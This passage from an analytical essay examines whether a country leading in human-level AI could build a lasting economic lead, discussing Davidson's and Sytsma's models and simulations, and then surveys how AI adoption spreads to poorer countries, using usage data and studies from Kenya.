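Suppose the speed-up is fourfold, so that software doubles in quality every month and a half instead of every six, and that the follower is six months behind. When the leader automates its research, its software is twice as good as the follower's. Over the next six months the leader's software improves 16-fold and the follower's only twofold, which leaves the leader's software 16 times as good. The follower then automates its own research. If both keep up the faster pace and neither copies the other, the leader's software stays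 16 times as good.

But if the leader runs out of easy improvements just as the follower automates, the follower has its own six months of fast progress while the leader is back at its old pace. The gap then shrinks back to two to one. An intelligence explosion could therefore give a country an enormous lead in software but no lasting advantage, unless it used the software to build factories, power stations or weapons while it was ahead.

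### Growth that favours the largest economy

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, which preserves their relative size. If two economies both grow by 3% a year and one is twice as large as the other, it will still be twice as large in a century.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this. A country today cannot quickly turn money into more workers. If AI and robots could do both desk work and physical work, a country could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce more output to spend. The larger the economy, the faster it would grow. The argument depends on automating physical work, so it would apply some time after AI could first do an accountant's job.

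Davidson illustrates this kind of growth with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is the number of years and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the economy grows at a yearly rate of *k* times its current size. The table follows two economies with starting sizes of 2 and 1 and a *k* of 0.01.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
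|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.0% | 51 |

At year 40, for example, the larger economy is 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 and the smaller is 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67. At year 50, the larger economy is infinite under the formula. No real economy can be infinite, so the formula can only describe growth until land, energy or something else runs short.

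The smaller economy takes 50 years to reach the larger one's starting size, and it stays 50 years behind. A fixed delay becomes a bigger gap as growth speeds up, as it does with the capability lag. A footnote to the Forethought essay gives an example closer to real economies. At 3% growth, a country whose output is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's output 128 times as large.

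Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. If they are right, the argument fails, because one country can come to produce nearly all output only if output doubles every couple of years or so. He thinks much faster doublings are physically plausible, perhaps within weeks at the limits of technology.

### Why the leader would need half the world economy

The formula treats each economy as closed. Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, so the unit that grows is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries, those countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

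He replies that a country could still outgrow the rest if it first reached more than half of world output. It could then do so even without trading, which would also give it a strong negotiating position. He thinks a country with only a quarter of world output could not pass the halfway mark simply by bargaining with others one at a time, because its threat to refuse to trade would be weak.

Davidson cites Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, as evidence that one country could produce more than half of world output. The American share can't rise eightfold, because it is already 25%. He instead multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, which raises it from one to three to eight to three. The United States would then produce 8/11 of world output, or about 73%, which he rounds to 70%. China's ratio would rise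 from one to four to eight to four, giving it two-thirds of world output.

Britain started from a small share of the world economy and took generations to rise, so its example is weak evidence that a country with a quarter of the world economy could do the same in a few decades. It would be much easier for a bloc, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output by Davidson's count.

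The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt every country. If the United States had more than half of world output and the break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, it would still have more than half. He adds that it could decouple gradually, and that a short period of slower growth might seem a small sacrifice when output was doubling every year.

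This reply assumes that the damage would be roughly equal. Suppose the United States produces 60% of world output when trade stops. If American output falls by two-thirds but other countries lose only one-third because they still have ASML and TSMC, the American share drops to 43%, and the others are on course to outgrow it. The case for gradual decoupling is more convincing, since American companies would have time to learn to make the missing machines, but other countries would also have time to prepare.

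### Copying, and what it would take to stop it

Davidson thinks by far the most serious objection is that followers can copy technologies the leader has to discover, and copying is usually easier. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. Britain lost its lead partly because the United States and Germany adopted industrial methods and built larger industries with them.

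AGI might make copying even harder to prevent. AI that can think but can't do physical work is most valuable alongside workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI shows workers in a German factory how to build robots with the machines they already have. American companies would compete fiercely to sell this help. The robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there.

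The American government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose the customers to Chinese rivals. A ban would also stop deals that both parties wanted. When an American company sells a robot to a German one, other Germans can take it apart and learn from it. Neither company has any reason to take that into account, although it reduces America's future share of world output. To prevent this, the government would have to block the sale or charge Germany for everything its engineers might learn.

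Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, and thinks many Americans would object to making everyone poorer, themselves included, to dominate other democracies. He considers two exceptions. A small group might seize power with obedient AI and then control trade as it pleased. More likely, the United States and its allies would work together to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending existing chip controls.

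Anthropic's *2028* (2026) already advocates part of that strategy. It says it is essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which is a much more modest aim than outgrowing the rest of the world, and it treats access to chips as the most important ingredient. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the policy as well as a security argument for it.

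The last objection Davidson considers is that a bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to start. He replies that they might accept the risk, find a way to bind themselves, or share an ideology that no smaller group could use to justify a second split. A single country would face less of this risk because its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

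He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether anyone will make that effort. Current American chip controls fall far short of it, since American companies still sell AI to most of the world.

A lead might also become permanent if the leading country used it to claim most of the solar system's energy, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. That country would stay ahead even after technology eventually stopped improving and other countries caught up technologically. Davidson does not know whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, especially if other countries saw what it was doing.

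Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled that every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since become somewhat more open to the idea, because a software intelligence explosion might produce AI good enough to make the doublings faster. The company's government would have strong reasons to intervene long before the ninth month.

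### Whether copying can keep up

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks Davidson expects too much from copying, because leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If foreign engineers need a year to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and the leader is progressing at 100 times the normal rate, the product will be a century of normal progress out of date by the time they succeed. Spying may also get harder once AI does most of the research, because few people will know anything worth stealing.

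Copying will speed up too if followers have good AI of their own. AI that speeds up invention should also speed up imitation, since copiers have a finished product or a public demonstration to guide them. However, the followers' AI would be worse than the leader's. If it made their engineers ten times as fast, copying would take them about five weeks, and the leader would make ten years of normal progress in that time.

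The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast the leader would be moving. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at about twice its earlier pace in October 2026. At that speed, a follower that takes a year to copy the leader is two years of normal progress behind, and history suggests that countries can close a gap of that size. At 100 times the normal speed, Kokotajlo has the better argument, at least until the explosion ends. Followers could still catch up afterwards if the leader needed many more years to turn its discoveries into an industrial base.

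### A model of leads that feed on themselves

Sytsma's model represents both possibilities in one set of equations. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc, in technology (*T*), in how widely they deploy AI (*D*) and in hardware (*H*). The gaps are logarithms, so zero means parity, about 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. *Y* is the resulting gap in income per person. The table uses simpler letters than Sytsma's.

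| Gap | How fast it changes | What the terms mean |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | φ + λ₁*T* + β × min(*D*, *H*) | A temporary head start, the gap's effect on itself, and lessons from running AI on a larger scale |
| Deployment | ξ + ρ*T* + λ₂*D* − τ × max(*D* − *H*, 0) | A temporary head start, the extra use that better AI attracts, the gap's effect on itself, and a brake when deployment outruns hardware |
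| Hardware | ψ + μ*Y* + λ₃*H* | A temporary head start, the hardware that extra income buys, and the gap's effect on itself |

The λ terms matter most. A negative λ means a gap shrinks over time as followers copy and invest. At λ = −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps the leader build even better AI, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Kokotajlo in effect disagree about the sign of λ₁.

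A lead can grow even when every λ is negative. Better AI attracts more users, and wider use gives developers data and experience that improve the AI. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel, and it outweighs the forces closing the gaps when β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. The lead fades if β and ρ are both 0.15 (a product of 0.0225) and grows if both are 0.25 (a product of 0.0625).

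This condition assumes that the leader has enough hardware, so Sytsma also considers shortages. The model separates economies that quickly build ordinary capital, such as factories, from those that build it slowly, which gives four cases.

| | Enough hardware | Not enough hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts quickly** | The lead grows if use and learning reinforce each other strongly enough | The lead grows if the leader's extra income buys hardware fast enough |
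| **Capital adjusts slowly** | The same condition applies, but incomes diverge later | Income, hardware, deployment and technology can still reinforce one another, with delays |

In all four cases, a positive λ₁ is enough to make the lead grow. Slow investment delays the income gap without preventing it.

A hardware shortage limits how much AI the leader can run, which could help the follower. Sytsma points out that it can also become a barrier to the follower if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware, runs more AI and earns still more. This loop requires very heavy spending. With fast capital (λ₁ = −0.15 and λ₃ = −0.25), the lead grows only if β × μ is greater than −0.15 × (−0.25 + μ). Sytsma equates a μ of 0.1 with spending an extra 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, a wartime level of effort, and at that level a β of 0.23 is enough. At 1% of GDP, roughly what the world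 now spends on AI, β would have to exceed 3.6, but Sytsma caps it at 1.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters. To see how much they matter, Sytsma first ran illustrative cases, all with the same six-month head start. When the gaps closed quickly and the feedbacks were weak, the follower caught up with the leader. With an intelligence explosion, the leader pulled far ahead. A very strong flywheel produced a similar income gap over 20 years, even though technology spread quickly.

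Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times, choosing each uncertain parameter at random from a wide range. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. A 24-month head start could by itself make the leader up to about seven times as strong as the follower in technology, deployment or hardware. The table shows the outcomes after 20 years, first for fast capital and then for slow capital.

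| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

Overall, the lead faded in about 21% of runs and grew in 79%. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In runs where the lead grew but did not reach 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

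If two countries start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years to open a 100-fold gap. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

These percentages depend on the range of λ₁ values tested, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in, and in those the lead was certain to grow. The runs in which it faded must all have come from the other three-eighths, where it faded a little more than half the time (21 / 37.5 ≈ 56%). If the range had ended at 0.10, only a quarter of the runs would have included an intelligence explosion, and the lead would have faded in about 42% of all runs instead of 21%.

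The extreme gaps depend even more on this choice. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Nearly four-fifths of all runs with an intelligence explosion reached that gap, compared with only about 5% of runs without one. Nearly all of that 5% reached it through the hardware loop, and they took longer than the runs with an intelligence explosion, which needed about ten years on average.

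The top of the range for λ₁ rests on some rough assumptions. Software progress of one doubling every six months is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automation makes this progress four times as fast, adding three times the original rate, that half of it matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after others have copied what they can. Multiplying these gives 0.53 (1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25), which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. Davidson and Kokotajlo dispute how much of the speed-up would survive copying. If only a tenth did, the result would be 0.21.

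The model also leaves out some forces that would help the follower. It has no explicit trade in goods and services, so the follower cannot buy and use the leader's AI, as most countries do now. Catching up also does not get easier in the model as the gap widens, although a follower that is far behind usually has more to copy. Sytsma notes that adding this effect could turn endless divergence into a very large but stable gap. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. Where people still matter to production, differences in AI use have less effect on income, at least until AI is very widely used.

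The simulations therefore give good reason to think that a lead could reinforce itself, but they offer little support for putting the chance at 79%. The most useful result is the difference between the two groups of runs. Anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, or that followers would quickly copy its results, should expect extreme national leads to be rare.

### When a follower tries to stop it

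Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could use against the leader once the leader became five times as rich. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research. Ecosystem containment discourages third countries from using the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table covers runs that would have reached a 100-fold gap without either policy.

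| Policy | Strength | Prevented with an intelligence explosion | Prevented without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 67% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial nearly always prevented the 100-fold gap, and when it failed, it delayed the gap by about seven years. When there was an intelligence explosion, strong denial usually failed and delayed the gap by little more than a year. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps caused by intelligence explosions if the follower started soon enough.

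Denial does poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because Sytsma assumed it would have a small effect. Even strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, so a value of 0.3 would fall to 0.24 and the explosion would continue. A policy that stopped the leader's research would do much better. The figures for runs without an explosion are less certain because they come from only about 80 runs.

These policies would be much harder for some followers than others. China could restrict rare earths, and a bloc that included Taiwan and the Netherlands could withhold chips and the machines that make them. Tarvia has nothing the leader needs. Its best option might be to use the leader's AI and try to keep a good share of the income, but that would not narrow the gap. Tarvians could become twice as rich while the leader became 200 times as rich, which Sytsma would count as a decisive advantage for the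 leader.

### How human-level AI could bring power, or fail to

Both treatments assume that a country with better AI will be able to use it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes on competition between the United States and China, argues that this is not automatic. AGI has to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and a government may sometimes find no workable way to turn it into wealth or influence.

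Stokes proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, control over the information people receive, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. He describes the work as informed speculation and offers no model to show which mechanism matters most. The work is still a useful check on the economic arguments, because a country could gain through one mechanism and lose through another.

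Davidson and Sytsma examine whether the first country could keep its lead through economic growth. But a country could build the best AI and still use it badly, as America's rank of 21st in AI adoption suggests.

Influence over information could last longer than a technical lead. If Tarvia's schools, newspapers and ministries relied on one country's AI, they would be slow to switch even after a rival's model became just as good. Stokes recommends that the United States offer other countries AI that is compatible with democracy and does not needlessly limit their choices, and that it counter the spread of authoritarian systems.

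A security scholar argues in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI would probably help the first country to build it, but that its military advantages would be uncertain and easy to overstate. Armies are used to adapting to what their enemies do, which makes an easy victory unlikely even for a perfect intelligence. This gives reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would bring the world domination in Bostrom's definition, but less reason to doubt that a lead that had been growing for 20 years would.

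If the first country lost control of its AI, its lead could turn into a disaster for itself and others. Sytsma's model excludes this by assuming that AI reliably does what its operators intend. A government that rushed to stay ahead might spend less time checking whether its AI did so, and the countries most likely to get AGI first could therefore also be taking the greatest risk.

The political effects could also work against the leading country. If AGI put millions of its citizens out of work, the government might spend its new wealth on keeping order, or voters might demand limits on the technology. Stokes recommends programmes to soften the effects on society, partly to keep the country united.

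He expects the choices facing Washington and Beijing to change over four phases: both pursue AGI, one gets close, one has it, and both have it. These phases could be hard to distinguish if AGI arrives gradually or if nobody outside the laboratory can tell that it has arrived. A trailing country might then miss the early period in which, Sytsma found, intervention works best.

Rivals would also be unlikely to let economic forces alone decide whether the lead lasts. Stokes advises the American government to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his argument, but a country on course to outgrow the rest of the world would have to protect its data centres from attack as well as its secrets from theft.

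## How quickly use spreads to other countries

Most countries will neither build human-level AI nor own much of the company that does. They will buy it, and will gain early only if they can afford it and use it well. People who expect it to spread quickly mostly cite its price.

### The argument from falling prices

In a 2017 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil responded to the worry that only the wealthy would have AI tools. He said that only the wealthy have new technologies while they still don't work, and that "by the time they work well, they're virtually free." He said the prices of computing, communication and genetic sequencing halve every year. He also expected free open-source designs to be "a great leveler".

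One of his examples was a girl in Africa who buys a $75 smartphone. He said the same computing power would have cost $1 trillion around 1960. By those figures, the price halved about every 20 months, which is slower than the yearly halving he described.

Kurzweil was too optimistic about how soon everyone would have a smartphone. He said in 2017 that there were three billion smartphones and that there would be six billion in a couple of years. In 2023 the mobile industry body GSMA counted 4.3 billion owners, a little over half of humanity.

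Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed a much faster decline for AI in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As evidence, he said the price per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list prices show a drop that large only for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. GPT-4o itself launched at between a sixth and a quarter of GPT-4's price.

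Altman's general claim has better support. A March 2025 Epoch AI analysis found that the price of the cheapest model able to reach a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. The cost of a finished task has probably fallen more slowly than the price per token, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer.

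All of these figures describe a fixed level of ability. The price of the best available AI might not fall at all, because developers can use cheaper computing to offer a better product at the same price. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month in 2023, and in late 2024 OpenAI added a $200 plan that offered more. Even the $20 plan would take about a fifth of the average income in a country at the top of the World Bank's low-income group. But OpenAI also offers a free version, and in 2025 it began selling a plan in India for less than $5 a month.

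Low wages delay the savings from AI, but the delay is shorter if AI's price falls quickly. Suppose an American accountant costs $80,000 a year and a Tarvian one $4,000. If the first AI accountant costs five times as much as the American, the most that the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows, its price starts at $400,000 a year.

| The AI becomes as cheap as | Required fall in price | Time if the price halves every year | Time if it falls tenfold every year |
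|---|---|---|---|
| An American accountant | 5-fold | 2.3 years | 8 months |
| A Tarvian accountant | 100-fold | 6.6 years | 2 years |

Tarvian firms would therefore wait between 16 months and just over four years longer than American ones, even though the price is the same everywhere. A firm that can't find an accountant at any wage might buy sooner. Firms can't buy the model at any price if a government or company withholds it, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

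### What happened with earlier technologies

History partly supports Kurzweil's optimism, but mainly about how soon technologies arrive. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studied how 25 technologies, from cotton spindles to heart surgery and the internet, spread through 139 countries over two centuries.

For each technology, the two economists draw a curve of its use over time in each country and compare the curves to measure adoption lag and intensity of use. If Tarvia's curve for personal computers has the same shape as a Western country's but runs 14 years later, Tarvia has an adoption lag of 14 years. If the Western country has 20 computers for every $1 million of economic output once both curves have levelled off, and Tarvia has 11, Tarvia's intensity of use is 55%. Because this measure allows for Tarvia's smaller economy, the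 gap in computers per person would be much wider.

The table shows average results for five of the technologies. The averages include Western countries, so they understate the gap between those countries and the rest.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Average intensity, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
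| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Comin and Mestieri also fitted trends to all 25 technologies. By those trends, a technology invented in 1820 took about 79 years to reach non-Western countries and 37 to reach Western ones. For one invented in 1983, the lags were about 14 and 11 years, so the difference shrank from about four decades to about three years. Over the same period, non-Western countries' intensity of use fell from about 55% of the Western level to 24%.

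The second trend is less steady than the first. Relative to Western countries, other countries used the telephone less intensively than they later used the internet. Comin and Mestieri found that a continuous widening of the gap fitted the data somewhat better than a single step around 1860. The data are good evidence that the gap is larger for modern technologies than for those of the early industrial revolution, but they don't show that each new technology spreads less evenly than the last.

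In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in technology adoption account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could cause a second divergence.

*The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (Comin, 2016) suggests that know-how is the most natural explanation for the growing gap in use between countries. A company often has to understand a technology before it can see what problem the technology would solve, and people gain that understanding by using earlier technologies. Countries that adopted earlier technologies first therefore kept getting better at adopting new ones. Comin finds explanations based on institutions or genetic differences less convincing, because those differences between countries have narrowed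 while the gap in use has grown.

Comin also thinks people exaggerate the potential for leapfrogging, in which a poor country skips a stage of technology. Mobile phones are the usual example, since they let millions of people do without landlines. He accepts the example but points out that people in rich countries found even more uses for mobile phones.

AI could break this pattern if it supplies the missing know-how. The owner of a steam engine had to learn elsewhere how to run a mill, but a Tarvian shopkeeper can ask an AI model how to keep the shop's books and how to use them. Comin's account is still a reason for caution, because the shopkeeper has to know which problems are worth asking about.

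### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it best, and that having the best inventors matters less. Such a technology, like electricity or computing, is useful in most parts of the economy. Its benefits come from thousands of firms changing how they work, which takes decades and requires many people with ordinary engineering skills.

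In one case, Ding examines competition between Germany and the United States before the First World War. Germany had outstanding scientists and led the new chemical industry. American firms were better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, which makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars could all use. American colleges also trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, most of whom would never make a scientific discovery. Ding credits this broad base of skills with much of America's rise to economic leadership.

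It is difficult to tell how much of that rise was due to engineers. The United States also had a huge domestic market, plenty of land and cheap raw materials. Ding examines only three industrial revolutions, too few to separate these causes statistically.

Human-level AI might also weaken Ding's argument by doing the engineers' work. If a firm can use an AI system to redesign its production, a country may not need a generation of trained people before it can benefit. Managers would still have to trust the new design, pay for it and persuade their staff to follow it. Ding's theory should therefore be less useful the less human help AI needs.

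### Who uses AI now

The countries that build the most AI do not have the largest share of people using it. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United States ranks 21st, having just risen from 24th. The United Arab Emirates leads, followed by Singapore, where 63.4% of working-age people use AI, and Norway, where 48.6% do. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the Emirates had extended its lead over Singapore by the second quarter.

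Among the other countries that Microsoft's researchers credited with frontier-level models, France ranked fifth in AI use in the first quarter, the United Kingdom eighth, Israel 13th, Canada 15th and South Korea 16th. China was not in the top 25. Income seems to predict use better than having frontier-level models does. The top 25 economies are all rich, and *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies.

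A ranking by share favours small countries. The United Arab Emirates has about nine million people of working age and the United States has about 220 million, so the United States has roughly ten times as many users despite ranking lower.

Microsoft estimates use from anonymous records of activity on its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. This covers far more countries than any survey could, but some estimates are rough. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and some countries with too little data get a regional average. China's absence from the top 25 is therefore weaker evidence than America's 21st place.

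Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 comes closer than Microsoft's count of users to measuring how heavily each country uses AI, because it counts conversations with Claude. It divides each country's share of those conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was 7 for Israel, 4.6 for Singapore, 3.6 for the United States, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria.

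The United States looks much stronger by this measure than by Microsoft's. One possible reason is that fewer Americans use AI but those who do use it heavily. Another is that Claude is an American product popular with programmers, and Anthropic doesn't offer it in China.

### The gap between rich and poor countries

Microsoft also compares the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, with the Global South. The table adds second-quarter figures from RYT9 and 凤凰网.

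| Period | Users in the Global North | Users in the Global South | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but the ratio has hardly changed because use has grown by about a quarter in both since early 2025. Microsoft's averages imply that the Global South has about 80% of the world's working-age people and nearly 70% of its AI users.

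Poor internet access explains much of the remaining difference. About 90% of people in the Global North are online, compared with 66% in the Global South. Among internet users, about 31% in the North and 23% in the South use AI, which cuts the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. This is a rough check, partly because Microsoft uses internet access to make its estimates.

Language also affects how quickly AI use spreads. In an earlier report, Microsoft found that use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after allowing for income and internet access. In Japan and South Korea, use rose quickly as models improved in the local languages. The models' accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from about 51% to over 90%, and Japan moved from 56th to 48th in Microsoft's ranking in under a year. New image tools came out in the same period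 and probably also contributed.

Poorer countries might catch up in other ways before they catch up in number of users. Andersson Lipcsey (2024), in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, measured links through trade, joint research and collaboration between firms. He found a large gap between 16 lower-middle-income countries and four European ones, which he judged to be narrowing. The study had no data on low-income countries, where catching up is likely to be hardest.

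### Why access may not be enough

A country can have cheap AI and many users and still gain little from it. Daniel Björkegren argues in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* that extra intelligence yields less where its complements, the things it works with, are scarce. In his example, millions of data scientists trying to help smallholder farmers probably wouldn't raise output much, because the farmers' main problems lie elsewhere, such as lacking a road to market.

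Some complements are easy to import. A Tarvian firm can use a data centre in another country if it has electricity and an internet connection. Digital records are harder to obtain. An AI system can manage a shop's stock if the shop records its sales in a database, but it can do very little with a paper notebook. Björkegren calls places with few digital records less "digitally legible", and they include many clinics, schools and markets in poor countries.

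He emphasises the shortage of knowledge workers most. Managers, technicians and professionals make up less than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 41% in high-income ones. Firms in rich countries introduce AI by asking these workers to use it in their existing jobs, starting with emails and slides. Countries with few knowledge workers have fewer people who can do this. If AI makes each of them 30% more productive and nothing else changes, a much smaller share of workers benefits in poorer countries.

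This argument is strongest for AI that assists people. AI that could do a whole job might help less educated workers more, because they could ask it for a complete marketing plan instead of help with a spreadsheet. Björkegren thinks even these systems would need experts to supervise them, whom the poorest countries may lack.

He also gives reasons why the returns could be high. A college degree raises wages slightly more in poorer countries than in richer ones, which suggests that skills are valuable there, although some of those graduates work in call centres that serve rich countries. If the price of intelligence falls far enough, people will also use it for work that was never worth hiring a person to do. A small furniture maker in Tarvia could use software to redesign its chairs, even though it could never have afforded a team of industrial engineers.

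### Small AI and its measured effects

The World Bank is more optimistic. Its *World Development Report 2026* says AI could help developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, mainly by making expertise less scarce. It recommends "small AI", low-cost tools for particular tasks that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. Governments would first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local languages and needs, and build their own frontier models last, if at all.

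Like Björkegren, the World Bank warns that without reliable infrastructure, good schools, strong institutions and local data, AI will raise productivity only slowly. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management as another obstacle. The World Bank differs from Björkegren mainly in thinking that simple tools can avoid some of these shortages. For example, a farmer doesn't need a data centre or a degree to act on a text message about tomorrow's rain.

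Many of the gains the World Bank describes come from predictive AI, such as weather forecasting, rather than from the general-purpose models that might reach human level. These gains show that cheap AI can help poor people, but they are weaker evidence of what human-level AI would do for a Tarvian bank or ministry.

Two studies in Kenya tested language models more directly. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no difference on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did just over 15% better with it, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The struggling owners asked about harder problems and seem to have been less able to use the answers.

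The other study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. An OpenAI model checked clinicians' decisions as they worked and warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients did not report a clear difference in how well they recovered. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

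The clinics had trained staff and electronic records that the model could read, while the business owners had to describe their problems and judge the advice themselves. This fits Björkegren's view that complements matter. It also suggests that Tarvia's government could start by digitizing its clinics' records now, so that it can use whatever model is cheap and good in five years, whoever builds it.

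Poor countries might even adopt some uses first. Björkegren notes that people there tend to worry less about AI taking their jobs, and that fewer rules protect human professionals. In New York, by contrast, lawmakers have proposed limits on chatbots giving advice that normally requires a licence. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, so a Kenyan patient is more likely to be choosing between an AI doctor and no doctor. However, that patient may find it harder to get compensation if the AI makes a mistake.

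## What a delay in adoption costs when growth speeds up

Suppose Tarvia's economy follows the same path as a richer country's but runs ten years behind. If both grow by 2% a year, the richer country has about 1.2 times Tarvia's income (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). At 18% a year, it has about 5.2 times Tarvia's income (1.18¹⁰ ≈ 5.23). As with the capability lag, the same delay produces a wider income gap when growth is faster.

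Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) is a post by Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries. He asks how much those countries would lose if AI made the leading economies grow very fast and reached everyone else late.

### Britain and Mali

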